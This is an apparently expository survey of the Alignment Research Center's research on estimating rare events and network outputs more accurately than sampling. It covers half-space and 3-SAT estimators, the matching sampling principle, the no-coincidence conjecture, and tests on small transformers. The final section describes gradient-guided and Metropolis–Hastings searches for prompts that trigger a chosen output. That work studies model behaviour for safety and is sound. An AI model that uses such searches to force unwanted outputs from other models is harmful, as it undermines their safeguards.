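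A 3-SAT formula is a list of m clauses about n true-or-false variables. Each clause contains three variables, any of which may be negated, and fails only if all three resulting statements are false. The goal is to estimate the share of the 2ⁿ possible assignments that satisfy every clause. Each clause rules out an eighth of the assignments, so the average share over random formulas is about (7/8)ᵐ.

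The permanent of an n × n matrix is the determinant without the minus signs. To calculate it, one picks an entry from each row with no two in the same column, multiplies them together, and adds up the products for all n! possible choices. If the entries are all 0 or 1, the permanent is the number of choices that contain no 0, and dividing it by n! gives the probability that a random choice contains no 0. For the matrix with rows (1, 1, 0), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 1), two of the six choices contain no 0, so the permanent is 2 and the probability is 1/3. Treating the rows as independent gives an estimate of (2/3)³, or about 0.30.

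### Multiplying in one half-space at a time

The half-space problem was the first that ARC tackled after it adopted sampling as its yardstick. Neyman and colleagues call it somewhat of a toy problem, though not a trivial one. Their algorithm is a deduction–projection estimator that keeps a polynomial in x:

1. Start with the constant polynomial 1.
2. Multiply it by the function that equals 1 inside the next half-space and 0 outside.
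3. Replace the result with the closest polynomial of degree at most d, measured by mean squared error over the sphere.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each remaining half-space. The average of the final polynomial is the estimate.

In the plane one can do this by hand. A direction x is then just an angle θ. If the boundary's perpendicular, pointing into the half-plane, is at angle α, the function that equals 1 inside the half-plane is

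½ + (2/π)·[cos(θ − α) − cos 3(θ − α)/3 + cos 5(θ − α)/5 − …]

On a circle, a polynomial of degree d is a constant plus sines and cosines of θ, 2θ and so on up to dθ. Dropping the sines and cosines of higher multiples of θ from a function therefore gives the closest polynomial of degree d.

Take three half-planes with perpendiculars at 0°, 60° and 90°, and let d = 1. After the first half-plane the polynomial is 0.5 + 0.637 cos θ. Multiplying by the second and keeping only terms up to degree 1 gives

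0.351 + 0.551 cos(θ − 30°)

The constant, 0.351, is the estimate for the first two half-planes together. Of this, 0.25 is what independence would give, and 0.101 comes from multiplying the two cosine terms, whose product has a positive average because the half-planes point in similar directions. The true share is 120° out of 360°, or 0.333. With the third half-plane, the constant becomes

½ × 0.351 + ½ × 0.551 × 0.637 × cos 60° = 0.263

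The directions inside all three half-planes run from 0° to 90°, so the true share is 0.25.

| Degree kept | Two half-planes | Three half-planes | Samples with the same error, for three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 12 |
| 1 | 0.351 | 0.263 | about 1,000 |
| 3 | 0.329 | 0.252 | about 41,000 |
| (True value) | 0.333 | 0.250 | |

Using degree 0 amounts to presuming independence. Degree 2 gives the same estimates as degree 1 here, because the series for a half-plane has no even terms.

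The polynomials in this example describe the half-planes poorly. The first polynomial is −0.14 in the direction opposite the perpendicular, where the true value is 0, and 1.14 along the perpendicular, where the true value is 1. The estimate is still fairly good because it depends only on averages of the polynomial multiplied by the remaining half-planes.

### Which information to keep

ARC turns this observation into a general method. Partway through the calculation, the head g is the product of the factors already included, and the tail f is the product of the remaining factors. The answer is the average of f(x)g(x). A simpler function can replace g if doing so barely changes that average for a typical tail, and the known distribution of the parameters determines what a typical tail looks like. ARC calls finding such a replacement mechanistic L² sketching.

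The solution uses standard linear algebra. Averaging f(x)f(y) over random tails for each pair of points x and y gives a table, or kernel. Its eigenfunctions are patterns over the inputs, and each eigenvalue is the average squared strength of its pattern in a random tail. The best simplified head keeps the patterns with the largest eigenvalues, and the largest eigenvalue among the dropped patterns limits the mean squared error.

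For half-spaces, no direction is special, so all patterns of the same degree have the same eigenvalue. There are about nʲ/j! independent patterns of degree j, and their eigenvalues add up to at most the tail's average square, so each eigenvalue is at most about j!/nʲ times that average. A projection that keeps every pattern up to degree d therefore has a squared error of at most about (d + 1)!/nᵈ⁺¹ times the product of the head's and tail's average squares. That product is roughly 2⁻ᵐ, which is also about the variance of a single Monte Carlo sample, so the factor (d + 1)!/nᵈ⁺¹ can be compared directly with the factor 1/N from averaging N samples.

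To match N samples, one sets d to the largest whole number with nᵈ ≤ N. With 100 dimensions and a million samples, d is 3. There are about 4.4 million independent patterns of degree 4, so the relative squared error from each projection is at most about one in 4.4 million. Raising d by one divides the error by about n and multiplies the number of coefficients by about n, much as adding an order of cumulants does for an MLP.

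### Why the Hermite basis is needed

A polynomial of degree 3 in 100 variables has a manageable 176,851 coefficients, but finding the closest polynomial can still take too long. If one writes it in the usual powers, such as x₁² and x₁x₂x₃, the terms overlap. For instance, the average of x₁² is not zero, so dropping an x₁² term changes the polynomial's average, and one has to adjust the constant to compensate. Finding the best adjustments is a linear regression, and Neyman and colleagues point out that it involves multiplying by a matrix with a row and a column for every coefficient. That matrix would have about 31 billion entries. Sampling needs only about 100 million multiplications per half-space, since each of the million samples takes one dot product of length 100.

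Neyman and colleagues avoided this by writing the polynomials in the Hermite basis, also used in covariance propagation, where x₁² − 1 replaces x₁². Terms of different degree are uncorrelated in that basis, so the projection drops the high-degree terms and leaves the others unchanged. Multiplication also becomes easier. A half-space depends on x only through the number c·x, so multiplying by it changes the polynomial only along the direction c, and there is no need to build the large matrix.

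### From half-spaces to clauses

The half-space algorithm relies on symmetry to identify the eigenfunctions in advance. Random 3-SAT has a similar symmetry, since renaming the variables or swapping true and false for any of them leaves the distribution of formulas unchanged. If we write true as 1 and false as −1, the eigenfunctions are products of different variables, such as x₂x₅x₉, and all products of the same number of variables have the same eigenvalue. So the algorithm can again keep the low-degree eigenfunctions.

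A clause is already a polynomial. The clause "x₁ or x₂ or x₃" equals

7/8 + (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃)/8

which is 0 when all three variables are −1 and 1 otherwise. Suppose the second clause is "not x₁, or x₄ or x₅". Presuming independence gives (7/8)², or 49/64, for the share of assignments that satisfy both. The first clause contains x₁/8 and the second −x₁/8, and the product of these two terms has average −1/64. Keeping terms of degree 1 therefore lowers the estimate to 48/64. This is exactly right, because no assignment can violate both clauses, and each rules out an eighth of the assignments. With many clauses the full product would have an enormous number of terms, and the projection keeps it manageable.

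Notes by Wilson Wu, the lead author of the work on wide random MLPs, put half-spaces and 3-SAT into one framework based on Gelfand pairs, a mathematical notion for cases where symmetry alone determines the eigenfunctions. Notes by Mike Winer give another algorithm for 3-SAT, based on simulating random walks. The algorithm requires each factor to have only a few nonzero coefficients when written as a sum of products of variables; a 3-SAT clause has eight. The coefficients can be of any size, as long as their signs are random. This weakens the randomness assumption somewhat, which could be useful for networks whose weights are not random draws.

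### Why permanents are harder

The permanent of a random 0/1 matrix has a symmetry that does not quite fit the Gelfand-pair framework, so Wilson Wu treats it separately. The results for the permanent are also weaker.

The difficulty of estimating the permanent depends heavily on the matrix's entries. ARC considers the problem trivial when each entry is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The n! products in the permanent are then uncorrelated and each has average zero, so one can compute as many products as the budget allows and count the rest as zero, as in the earlier estimate for the Liouville function. If the permanent is divided by n!, even guessing zero has a mean squared error of only 1/n!, whereas sampling N products has one of about 1/N.

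When the entries are 0 or 1, the products are correlated. Two products that share several entries tend to be both 0 or both 1, because a single 0 among the shared entries makes both products 0. The estimator has to account for these correlations without going through every pair of products.

### How strong the results are

ARC reports that its methods for half-spaces and 3-SAT roughly match or outperform sampling up to logarithmic factors, so they could still do worse than sampling by a factor that grows like the logarithm of the problem's size. Its methods for 0/1 permanents are further behind. In November 2025, Neyman and colleagues had listed permanents of random matrices among the problems they had solved, so ARC's later claim is more modest.

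The supporting arguments are in the internal notes, so they have had less scrutiny than the theorems on random MLPs. ARC hopes to turn the notes into a paper but may not for some time. Neyman and colleagues say the half-space algorithm competes with sampling in practice as well as in theory, but neither post gives measurements. They also say the algorithm is technically too slow for some combinations of parameters, outside the range that interests them most.

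Matching sampling is easy when the probability is tiny. The intersection of thirty random half-spaces covers on average about a billionth of the sphere, so with a budget of a million samples, even guessing zero is more accurate than sampling. For m half-spaces, a guarantee of doing as well as sampling becomes informative only when the budget exceeds roughly 2ᵐ samples. The polynomial method may well do better than its guarantee at smaller budgets, as cumulant propagation did for rare events in wide networks, but ARC has not published a test of this.

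Researchers who study random k-SAT, in which each clause contains k variables, often set a stricter standard. They want to estimate the number of satisfying assignments to within a small percentage of that number, even when it is a tiny share of all possible assignments. According to *Fast Almost-Uniform Sampling of Random k-SAT Solutions* (2026), Galanis, Goldberg, Guo and Yang were the first to achieve this for formulas in which the number of clauses per variable grows exponentially with k. These results depend on the formulas being random. Under the usual complexity assumptions, approximate counting for arbitrary formulas becomes hard once variables appear in about 2^(k/2) clauses, but researchers can handle random formulas whose variables appear in many more. We therefore can't infer much about worst-case formulas, or anything else with deliberate structure, from ARC's result for random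 ones.

Methods from physics also predict how many satisfying assignments a random formula has. *The Random k-SAT Gibbs Uniqueness Threshold Revisited* (Chatterjee, Coja-Oghlan and colleagues, 2025) proves that the prediction is correct when the formula has few enough clauses per variable. But like mean-field theory for networks, the prediction describes typical formulas rather than any particular one.

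ARC improved on its earlier result for random formulas in December 2026, when Hilton and colleagues reported that the same methods can beat sampling by a logarithmic factor on random k-SAT, under a stricter measure of error.

### Correlated and learned half-spaces

As in the estimation problem for a random network, every parameter in these problems is drawn at random, and the estimator must give an answer for the particular draw. It needs no advice in either case, because there is no learned structure to point out. ARC regards random networks as the base case for later work on trained ones, and it studied the product problems partly to collect methods that might apply more widely. Unlike the layers of a network, which each act on the output of the layer before, the factors here all act directly on x, so the half-space problem involves only one layer of neurons, however many half-spaces there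 are.

Neyman and colleagues left open the case where the half-spaces are drawn from a Gaussian with a general covariance matrix, which makes some directions more common than others. They believe they have solved this for one special family of covariance matrices, apart from some details. In general, though, the rotational symmetry is lost, and patterns of the same degree no longer have the same eigenvalue. The general case matters for neural networks because neurons after the first layer receive correlated inputs, and half-spaces with evenly distributed directions and correlated inputs are mathematically equivalent to half-spaces with unevenly distributed directions and independent inputs. ARC's post of May 2026 gives no general solution, but reports that the approach has worked where the factors and distributions are symmetric enough.

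The other open case is half-spaces that a learning algorithm has adjusted to reduce some loss. Neyman and colleagues do not know whether this setting is simple enough for an estimator to work without advice. If it isn't, someone would have to find a way to build up the advice during training. In June 2026, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center acknowledged that the group did not yet fully understand any non-trivial problem in which an estimator has to be given information about structure.

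## Attempts to define a good estimator formally

Each of ARC's algorithms handles one kind of problem. ARC has also tried to define mathematically what makes any estimator good, which would give it a way to judge new methods and a precise statement to prove.

### Errors that an estimator cannot predict

ARC's 2022 paper listed some properties that every heuristic estimator should have. For instance, its estimate of a sum should equal the sum of its estimates of the terms, and if an argument proves that a quantity is at least zero, the estimate shouldn't be negative. These properties turned out to be too weak. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) mentions an algorithm for logic circuits that has both properties but changes its estimates when given an additional argument containing no useful information.

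Another proposed requirement, the principle of unpredictable errors, is that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. The idea comes from Bayesian probability, where someone who expects to raise an estimate tomorrow should raise it today.

Their running example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. With no arguments, a sensible estimate is 20 × 4.5 = 90. A calculation showing that the digit for √101 is 5 moves the estimate to 90.5, and another showing that the digit for √102 is 4 moves it back to 90. After all twenty calculations it reaches the true value, 78. The estimator should not be able to tell beforehand in which direction the next calculation will move it. If G(Y | Π) is the estimate of Y given a set of arguments Π, and Π′ is a part of Π, this becomes

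G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′)

When the estimator is given only Π′, its estimate of what it would output given all of Π should equal its current estimate of the quantity.

This equation has two drawbacks. An estimator could satisfy it by recognising expressions of this form and treating them as a special case. The equation also does little to constrain what G should return for an ordinary sum or product, because even its simplest instance contains the estimator's own code.

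Christiano and colleagues therefore replaced the outer estimate with a real average over many problems. They call an estimator f accurate with respect to a predictor X if

average of (Y − f(Y)) · X = 0

over some chosen distribution of problems Y. The predictor is typically something easy to compute from the problem. The condition holds exactly when adding a multiple of X to f would not reduce the mean squared error. For example, let Y = 2c₁ + 3c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are independent standard Gaussians, and let the estimator be 3c₂. Its errors average zero, so it is accurate with respect to the constant 1. But it is not accurate with respect to c₁, because the average of 2c₁ · c₁ is 2. The estimator has ignored what c₁ reveals about Y.

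Accuracy also provides a way to merge the estimates from several arguments. Linear regression finds the weighted sum of the estimates with the smallest mean squared error, and that sum is accurate with respect to each of them. Christiano and colleagues tried this on two problems and encountered difficulties with both.

### Gaussian products and permanents

The first problem was to estimate the average product of Gaussian variables that have mean zero but vary together. As with the random weights in the proof for MLPs, the exact answer is a sum over all the ways of pairing the variables up. With four variables this gives

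E[Z₁Z₂Z₃Z₄] = Σ₁₂Σ₃₄ + Σ₁₃Σ₂₄ + Σ₁₄Σ₂₃

where Σ₁₂ is the covariance of Z₁ and Z₂. With 20 variables there are 654,729,075 terms. An argument can add up some of them. If one splits the 20 variables into five groups of four and pairs only within groups, a product of five short sums covers 243 terms at once.

Suppose two arguments each cover *a* terms and have *c* in common. When the covariances are independent standard Gaussians, regression gives both partial sums the weight *a*/(*a* + *c*). The weight is 1 if the arguments share no terms, so regression adds the sums, and ½ if they are identical, so it averages them. This is the desired behavior, but it requires knowing *c*. Each argument can cover exponentially many terms, and Christiano and colleagues proved that counting the shared ones is at least as hard as counting the satisfying assignments of a 3-SAT formula. Their method for estimating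 *c* by sampling may take exponentially long when the two partial sums are nearly the same. They conjecture that no efficient method can merge such arguments with perfect accuracy.

For permanents, regression was easy to compute but gave bad estimates. Presuming independence in different ways yields three estimates for an n × n matrix:

- the matrix estimate, n! × (the average entry)ⁿ
- the row estimate, n! × the product of the row averages
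- the column estimate, n! × the product of the column averages

Take the matrix with rows (1, 1, 1), (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0), whose permanent is 1. The matrix estimate is 1.78, and the row and column estimates are both 1.33. A natural way to combine them starts from the matrix estimate and corrects it once for the rows and once for the columns:

row estimate × column estimate / matrix estimate = 1.33 × 1.33 / 1.78 = 1.00

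Christiano and colleagues instead fitted the regression to matrices with independent Gaussian entries. For 3 × 3 matrices, the result is roughly 0.87 × (row estimate + column estimate) − 0.30 × matrix estimate, which gives 1.80 here. The regression can give a negative estimate even for a matrix with no negative entries, whose permanent cannot be negative. For example, if a 3 × 3 matrix has a single 1 and eight 0s, the row and column estimates are zero and the matrix estimate is positive, so the regression gives about −0.002.

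The product formula avoids this, but Christiano and colleagues know of no natural distribution of matrices over which its errors average zero. The worse of the two estimates therefore does better on accuracy. Accuracy is a property of sums and suits regression, whereas the better formula multiplies its corrections. Christiano and colleagues also disliked having to choose a distribution of problems, because the choice seemed arbitrary and the estimate was supposed to depend only on the arguments.

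They concluded that accuracy was the wrong definition of a good estimator but had no replacement. They also left open how an estimator should treat cherry-picked arguments, such as one that calculates all the positive terms of a sum and none of the negative ones. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) says in its *Research update* that most of this work dates from 2023. The matching sampling principle, which ARC announced in November 2025, concerns how well an estimator performs rather than how it should reason.

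### The matching sampling principle in full

In the version that Neyman and colleagues endorse, the network takes two inputs, a context c and an input x, and the task is to estimate its average output over random x for a given c. The principle then runs as follows. For every architecture there is an estimator G such that, for every setting of the weights, there is some advice, at most a constant times as long as the list of weights, with which G meets three conditions at every tolerance ε:

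1. G takes at most a constant times as long as running the network 1/ε² times.
2. The squared error of G, averaged over random contexts, is at most ε² times the variance of a single output, also averaged over contexts.
3. G is mechanistic.

The order of these clauses means that one estimator must work for the whole architecture, so nobody can build the answer for a particular network into it. The advice may depend on the weights, but the same advice must work for every context and tolerance.

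The context is included so that the advice can't simply state the network's average output for G to copy. With a random context of 100 bits there are about 10³⁰ different averages, and *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* points out that a table of them would exceed the length limit. The limit excludes such a table only if there are many contexts. A table for a ten-bit context has 1,024 entries and would easily fit, so only the third condition excludes it. The principle requires a small error on average rather than for every context because a context could itself encode an arbitrary program, and the advice would contain nothing about that program.

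ARC's results on random MLPs and random half-spaces, which need no advice, are special cases in which c contains all the random weights or half-spaces.

Neyman and colleagues limit the length of the advice partly because they want to learn it alongside the weights with a similar amount of compute. They also argue that it would take an outrageous coincidence for an object to have structure that takes much longer to describe than the object itself.

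To show why advice should be enough, they imagine a circuit with 100 input bits that outputs 1 on 49% of inputs, when one would naively expect 50%. The reason may be that several gates share inputs, and the advice can include that fact. Or it may be that only the first ten bits matter, and the circuit happens to output 1 on 49% of their 1,024 settings. In that case there is no deeper reason for the 49%, but the advice can identify the bits that matter, and G can then check all 1,024 settings.

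If the budget covers only 512 runs, G checks 512 settings and assumes that half of the others output one. For a circuit whose 1,024 outputs are random, the squared error is then 512/1,024², or 1/2,048, of the variance of a single output, compared with 1/512 for sampling. So even with perfect advice the advantage can be as small as a factor of four, which is why the principle states only that G can match sampling.

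Matching plain sampling for every architecture would still be a strong result. One can treat any cleverer sampling method that is right on average as a program that takes random numbers as input. The principle then applies to that program, so some mechanistic estimator should match the cleverer method too.

### Advice built during training

Knowing that good advice exists is of little use if nobody can find it, so Neyman and colleagues state a second version, called "train and explain". For every training algorithm, there should be an explaining algorithm that starts from the same random seed, produces the advice, and takes at most a constant multiple of the training time. The error is now averaged over random seeds as well as contexts. If explaining takes as long as training, the total time doubles, which they consider a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe.

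An essay by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center gives a reason to follow a network's training instead of studying its finished weights. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so that its code reveals nothing useful beyond its outputs. If a network's weights were scrambled like this, analysing them afterwards would be hopeless, but an algorithm that had tracked them through training might still capture their structure.

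In this version, G has to use the advice without checking it. Suppose training consists of trying many random networks and keeping the one with the most unusual average output. The explaining algorithm has access to the search and can report that the network is an extreme case, but it has no short proof of this. Neyman and colleagues accept such unproved claims because the guarantee covers the explaining algorithm and the estimator together. They estimate that verifying the advice would multiply G's running time by the number of weights, making it too slow for a real network.

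Neyman and colleagues also consider the case where the "architecture" is a general-purpose computer and the "weights" are a program that runs on it for a limited time. An estimator for this case would yield estimators for all the others, since a program can simulate any network. In a version they call arguably bold, the program is instead drawn at random and placed in the context. G then receives no advice, so to reach ever smaller errors it would have to find the structure of any program by itself.

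Monte Carlo sampling meets the first two conditions of the principle without any advice, so the only substantive condition is the third, which requires the estimator to be mechanistic. Nobody has defined "mechanistic", though ARC's researchers say they agree well enough on what counts for the principle to guide their work. Without a definition, nobody can prove or refute the principle, and a computer can't check whether a proposed estimator satisfies it.

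### Coincidences and random networks

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) bases its confidence that suitable advice exists on the no-coincidence principle, which is that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. ARC takes the principle from a paper by the mathematician Timothy Gowers on why mathematicians believe unproved statements.

ARC has turned one case of this into a precise conjecture, the computational no-coincidence conjecture. It concerns random reversible circuits, which turn 3n input bits into 3n output bits from which the input can be recovered. The coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. For n = 10, about a million inputs end in 10 zeros, and each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also does. The expected number of these outputs is about 1,024, and if the outputs were independent, the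 probability of getting none would be about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵.

According to the conjecture, there is a fast checking program that takes a circuit and a piece of advice and either accepts or rejects. Every circuit with the coincidence has some advice that makes the program accept, while at least 99% of random circuits have none. The program may therefore wrongly accept a small fraction of random circuits, which a proof checker may not do. Unlike the matching sampling principle, this conjecture contains no undefined terms.

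In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) looked for neural networks that could replace the circuits in the conjecture. They needed random networks whose outputs on different inputs are nearly independent, because otherwise one can't say how unlikely a coincidence is. They found that very wide random networks have this property exactly when the activation function is nonlinear and averages zero over a standard Gaussian. Tanh meets both conditions, but ReLU and GELU need a constant subtracted first.

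The reason is visible in the Hermite coefficients from covariance propagation. If the pre-activations for two inputs have correlation ρ at one layer of a very wide network, their correlation at the next layer is

(a₀² + a₁²ρ + a₂²ρ²/2! + a₃²ρ³/3! + …) / E[φ(z)²]

where the average is over random weights. With ρ = 0 only a₀² remains, and a₀ is the average of the activation function. For the ReLU, two unrelated inputs therefore have correlation 0.32 after one such step, 0.49 after two and 0.60 after three, and the correlation keeps rising towards 1. If one subtracts 0.399 from the ReLU, its average becomes zero. A correlation of 0.5 then falls to 0.43 and 0.36, and eventually shrinks by about 27% per layer.

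The random ReLU networks in most of ARC's experiments thus behave quite unlike random functions, and their outputs on different inputs become more alike as depth increases. Dunbar and Aaronson's result is also limited because it relies on an expansion that drops terms of order 1/n² and shows only that the dependence between outputs shrinks polynomially as the width grows. For random reversible circuits, other researchers have proved that the dependence is exponentially small.

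Dunbar and Aaronson then state a no-coincidence conjecture for tanh networks with n inputs and n outputs. The coincidence is that none of the 2ⁿ inputs made up of 1s and −1s gives an output whose numbers are all negative. They take no position on whether the conjecture is true. As stated, the coincidence doesn't seem to be rare. Each input gives an all-negative output with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so a network should have one such input on average. If the outputs were independent, apart from the sign symmetry of tanh, about 37% of networks would have none. The checking program would have to accept all of these networks but at most 1% of networks overall. The coincidence would be rare enough if the condition applied to only half of the output numbers. The paper's result on near-independence does not depend on this detail.

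### A strict advantage over sampling

ARC next looked for a formal property that could replace the word "mechanistic". Hilton and colleagues conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always does strictly better than sampling, even if only slightly. If so, one could search for estimators with a strict advantage and hope to find mechanistic ones. AI systems are much better at working with a purely formal target than with an informal one.

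They measured the advantage by cumulative squared error. To calculate it, one gives the estimator a budget equal to one run of the program, then two runs, then three, and so on, and adds up its mean squared errors at all these budgets. If each error is divided by the variance of a single output, the total for sampling is

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …

This sum grows without limit, because the terms from 1/3 to 1/4 add up to more than ½, as do those from 1/5 to 1/8, those from 1/9 to 1/16, and so on. But it grows slowly. The total after N terms is about ln N + 0.58, which is only 14.4 for a million terms.

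An estimator's errors must be smaller than those of sampling by roughly a logarithmic factor for their total to be finite. Up to a budget of a million runs, the errors of sampling add up to 14.4, so an estimator whose total never exceeds 1 must have errors about 14 times smaller, on average across small and large budgets. Reducing the errors by a constant factor is not enough, because the sum of 1/(4N) also grows without limit. Even an error of 1/(N ln N) gives an infinite total, but an error of 1/(N (ln N)²) gives a finite one.

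The circuit that depends on only ten of its input bits shows how the total can be finite. After m checks the relative error is (1,024 − m)/1,024², which reaches zero once G has checked every setting of those bits. These errors add up to about ½. With 20 relevant bits, G would need about a million checks to finish, but the total would still be about ½. It matters that the total doesn't grow with the number of relevant bits, because any program with finitely many inputs has a finite total if G eventually runs it on all of them.

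Hilton and colleagues found mechanistic estimators with a finite total for several problems:

- the share of assignments that satisfy a random k-SAT formula
- the value of a contraction of random tensors (a sum over products of tables)
- the covariance of the output when one applies a series of linear operations, even in the worst case

The last result stands out because it doesn't rely on random parameters, though linear operations lack the activation functions that make networks difficult.

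### The counterexample

After about six months of work, when the paper was nearly ready for release, an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to the general conjecture in a direct collaboration between ARC and OpenAI. ARC verified the result in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. In December 2026 ARC released the paper in roughly its original form together with the counterexample.

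The counterexample disproves only a version of the conjecture that counts an estimator's lookups in a random table, whereas the main conjecture counts all computation. Hilton and colleagues consider the main conjecture very likely false too, but fully disproving it may require assuming that certain problems are hard to compute.

They published only a short technical summary, which another OpenAI model wrote. In the construction, an input starts in one of B states and passes through B layers of random tables, each of which sends every state to a random new one. The output depends on which half of the states the input ends up in. Inputs in the same group use the same table, and the groups merge into much larger ones from layer to layer. The program stores stretches of earlier paths and jumps ahead when it reaches one, so it does not have to follow every step. These shortcuts reduce the computation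 needed for each run. They also reduce the computation the estimator is allowed, because the conjecture measures that limit in runs of the program.

Hilton and colleagues say they understand the counterexample well enough to be confident that it is a fundamental obstacle and not a loophole in the wording. It counts against the hope of finding a simple formal substitute for the matching sampling principle, and against the paper's general strategy of building estimators by breaking the answer into independent contributions.

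They regard it as only weak evidence against the matching sampling principle itself. This seems reasonable, because an estimator four times as accurate as sampling at every budget would comfortably satisfy the principle and still have an infinite total. However, the only part of the idea that ARC fully formalized has failed, and the principle remains as hard to test as before.

Even if the conjecture had been true, a strict advantage would not have distinguished mechanistic estimators from all others, because quasi-Monte Carlo often has one too and is not mechanistic. Hilton and colleagues no longer prioritize this line of research, though they still sometimes find a strict advantage useful as a target for AI systems, and many of their mechanistic estimators have one.

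The work took about a person-year. Hilton and colleagues call spending that time a strategic mistake, even given what they knew then, because they could have predicted that AI systems would soon have a good chance of solving such a formal problem for them. They have since put more effort into conceptual work, writing and infrastructure, to prepare for AI systems that are even better at technical problems.

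## Rare outputs of small language models

ARC's proofs, and most of the experiments described so far, concern networks, formulas or half-spaces drawn at random. Trained language models are harder, because training fills them with structure that an estimator has to find. ARC tried low probability estimation on such models before it adopted sampling as the standard of comparison for its methods. In October 2024 Wu and Hilton posted the first test on trained transformers, which they presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. Methods that search for inputs that trigger the rare output gave the best estimates, and the method based on ARC's ideas came second.

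### The task

A transformer language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a score called a logit. Chatbots usually pick the next token at random, favouring those with high logits, but Wu and Hilton always took the token with the highest logit, so each prompt had only one possible output. They chose a target token, such as "tree", and asked how likely it was to have the highest logit on a random prompt.

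They used three models, with 1, 2 and 4 layers, trained on web text and Python code. Each had a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens and activation vectors of 512 numbers. The random prompts came from eight distributions, which Wu describes in his thesis:

| Name | Tokens | Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| hex | 33 | Random hexadecimal characters |
| camel | 33 | Capitalised word pieces from Python code, run together |
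| colon | 34 | Pieces of Python code, ending with a colon |
| if | 34 | Pieces of Python code, starting with "if" |
| caps | 21 | "He screamed:" or "She screamed:", then capital letters and punctuation |
| english | 26 | English words and punctuation |
| spanish | 25 | Pieces of Spanish text |
| icl | 29 | A list such as "A for American R for Return", ending with a random letter and "for" |

Apart from the fixed parts, each token is an independent random draw, weighted by how common it is in the relevant kind of text, so most prompts are gibberish. Wu and Hilton developed their methods on the first four distributions and ran them on the last four only after finalizing them. The results were qualitatively the same on both sets.

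To estimate the true probabilities, the researchers ran each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) prompts from each distribution. For each model and distribution, they picked 256 random tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, which gives 6,144 estimation problems in total. A token with probability 10⁻⁹ appears only about four times in 2³² prompts, so the measured values at the bottom of the range are uncertain by roughly half.

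Each method could make up to 2¹⁶ (65,536) model calls. A token with probability 10⁻⁷ has less than a 1% chance of appearing even once across that many random prompts.

### Scoring the estimates

To score the ratio of truth to estimate, Wu and Hilton used a loss based on the Itakura–Saito divergence. If r is that ratio, the loss is

r − ln r − 1

which is zero when the estimate is exactly right. An estimate ten times too high has a loss of 1.4, and one ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, whether the truth is 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁹. The loss is also a proper scoring rule: someone who is unsure of the true probability minimises the expected loss by reporting the average of the values they consider possible.

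Several of the methods often return zero, which would give an infinite loss. Wu and Hilton therefore replaced each raw estimate x with a·xᶜ + b, and chose the constants a, b and c to minimise the loss for each method and input distribution. To avoid rewarding overfitting, they scored each token using constants fitted to the other tokens. This correction turns a method that always returns zero into a constant guess, and they used the best constant guess to represent naive sampling.

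The correction relies on the true probabilities of the other tokens, which would be unknown in a real application. The scores therefore mainly measure how well each method separates likelier tokens from less likely ones, and are a weaker measure of how accurate its raw estimates are. Wu and Hilton also scored the methods by squared error in log-probability and got qualitatively identical results.

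### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws prompts from a distribution that makes the target output more common, then corrects for the change. Each sampled prompt x that produces the target counts as p(x)/q(x) instead of 1, where p(x) is its probability under the original distribution and q(x) is its probability under the new one. Prompts that don't produce the target count as 0. The average over all sampled prompts equals, in expectation, the target's probability under the original distribution.

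Suppose a prompt has three independent tokens, each of which is an exclamation mark 1% of the time, and the model outputs the target only when all three are exclamation marks. The true probability is 0.01³, or one in a million. Now raise the share of exclamation marks to 50%. An eighth of the new prompts produce the target, and each of these counts as (0.01/0.5)³ = 0.000008. A sample of 1,000 prompts contains about 125 of them, so the estimate is

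125 × 0.000008 / 1,000 = 0.000001

with a typical error of about 8%. Ordinary sampling would need some 140 million prompts to be as accurate.

The new distribution also has to cover the other ways of producing the target. Suppose three question marks also produce it, and each token is a question mark 1% of the time. The true probability is then two in a million. Raising exclamation marks to 50% lowers question marks to about 0.5%, so three question marks appear once in about 8 million prompts. A sample of 1,000 will almost certainly miss them and give an estimate of one in a million, half the true value. If one such prompt is sampled, it gets a weight of 7.8, and the estimate is nearly 4,000 times too high. Hilton described this trade-off in his October 2025 talk. The ideal distribution makes all the triggering inputs more common by the same factor, but a search tends to concentrate on a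 small subset of them.

Wu and Hilton tried two ways of choosing the new distribution. Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling keeps the tokens independent and changes how common each one is:

1. Draw a batch of prompts from the current distribution, starting with the original one.
2. For each prompt, calculate the gradient of the target's logit. This gives a linear estimate of how much the logit would change if any other token stood in any given position.
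3. Average these estimates over the batch to get a score for every token in every position, and blend the scores with those from earlier batches.
4. Multiply each token's original probability by exp(score/T), where T is a constant called the temperature, and rescale the probabilities so that they sum to 1.
5. Repeat with the new distribution. The final answer is the average of the importance sampling estimates from all the batches.

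With T = 1, if one token's score is 2 higher than another's, the ratio of its probability to the other's is multiplied by e², or about 7.4. A higher temperature keeps the new distribution closer to the original.

This method's weakness is that it treats tokens separately. If the target's logit is high only when the last two tokens are the same, no single token stands out as helpful.

Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling scores the whole prompt instead. It aims to draw each prompt x with a probability proportional to p(x)·exp(M(x)/T), where M(x) is the target's logit on that prompt. Nobody can draw from this distribution directly, because that would mean computing the logit on every possible prompt. The method takes a random walk instead:

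1. Start from a random prompt.
2. Pick a position at random and propose a new token for it, favouring tokens that are common in that position and that the gradient suggests will raise the target's logit.
3. Accept or reject the change by the Metropolis–Hastings rule, a standard formula which ensures that the walk eventually visits each prompt in proportion to its intended probability.
4. Discard the early steps, when the walk still depends on its starting point, and record the prompts after that.

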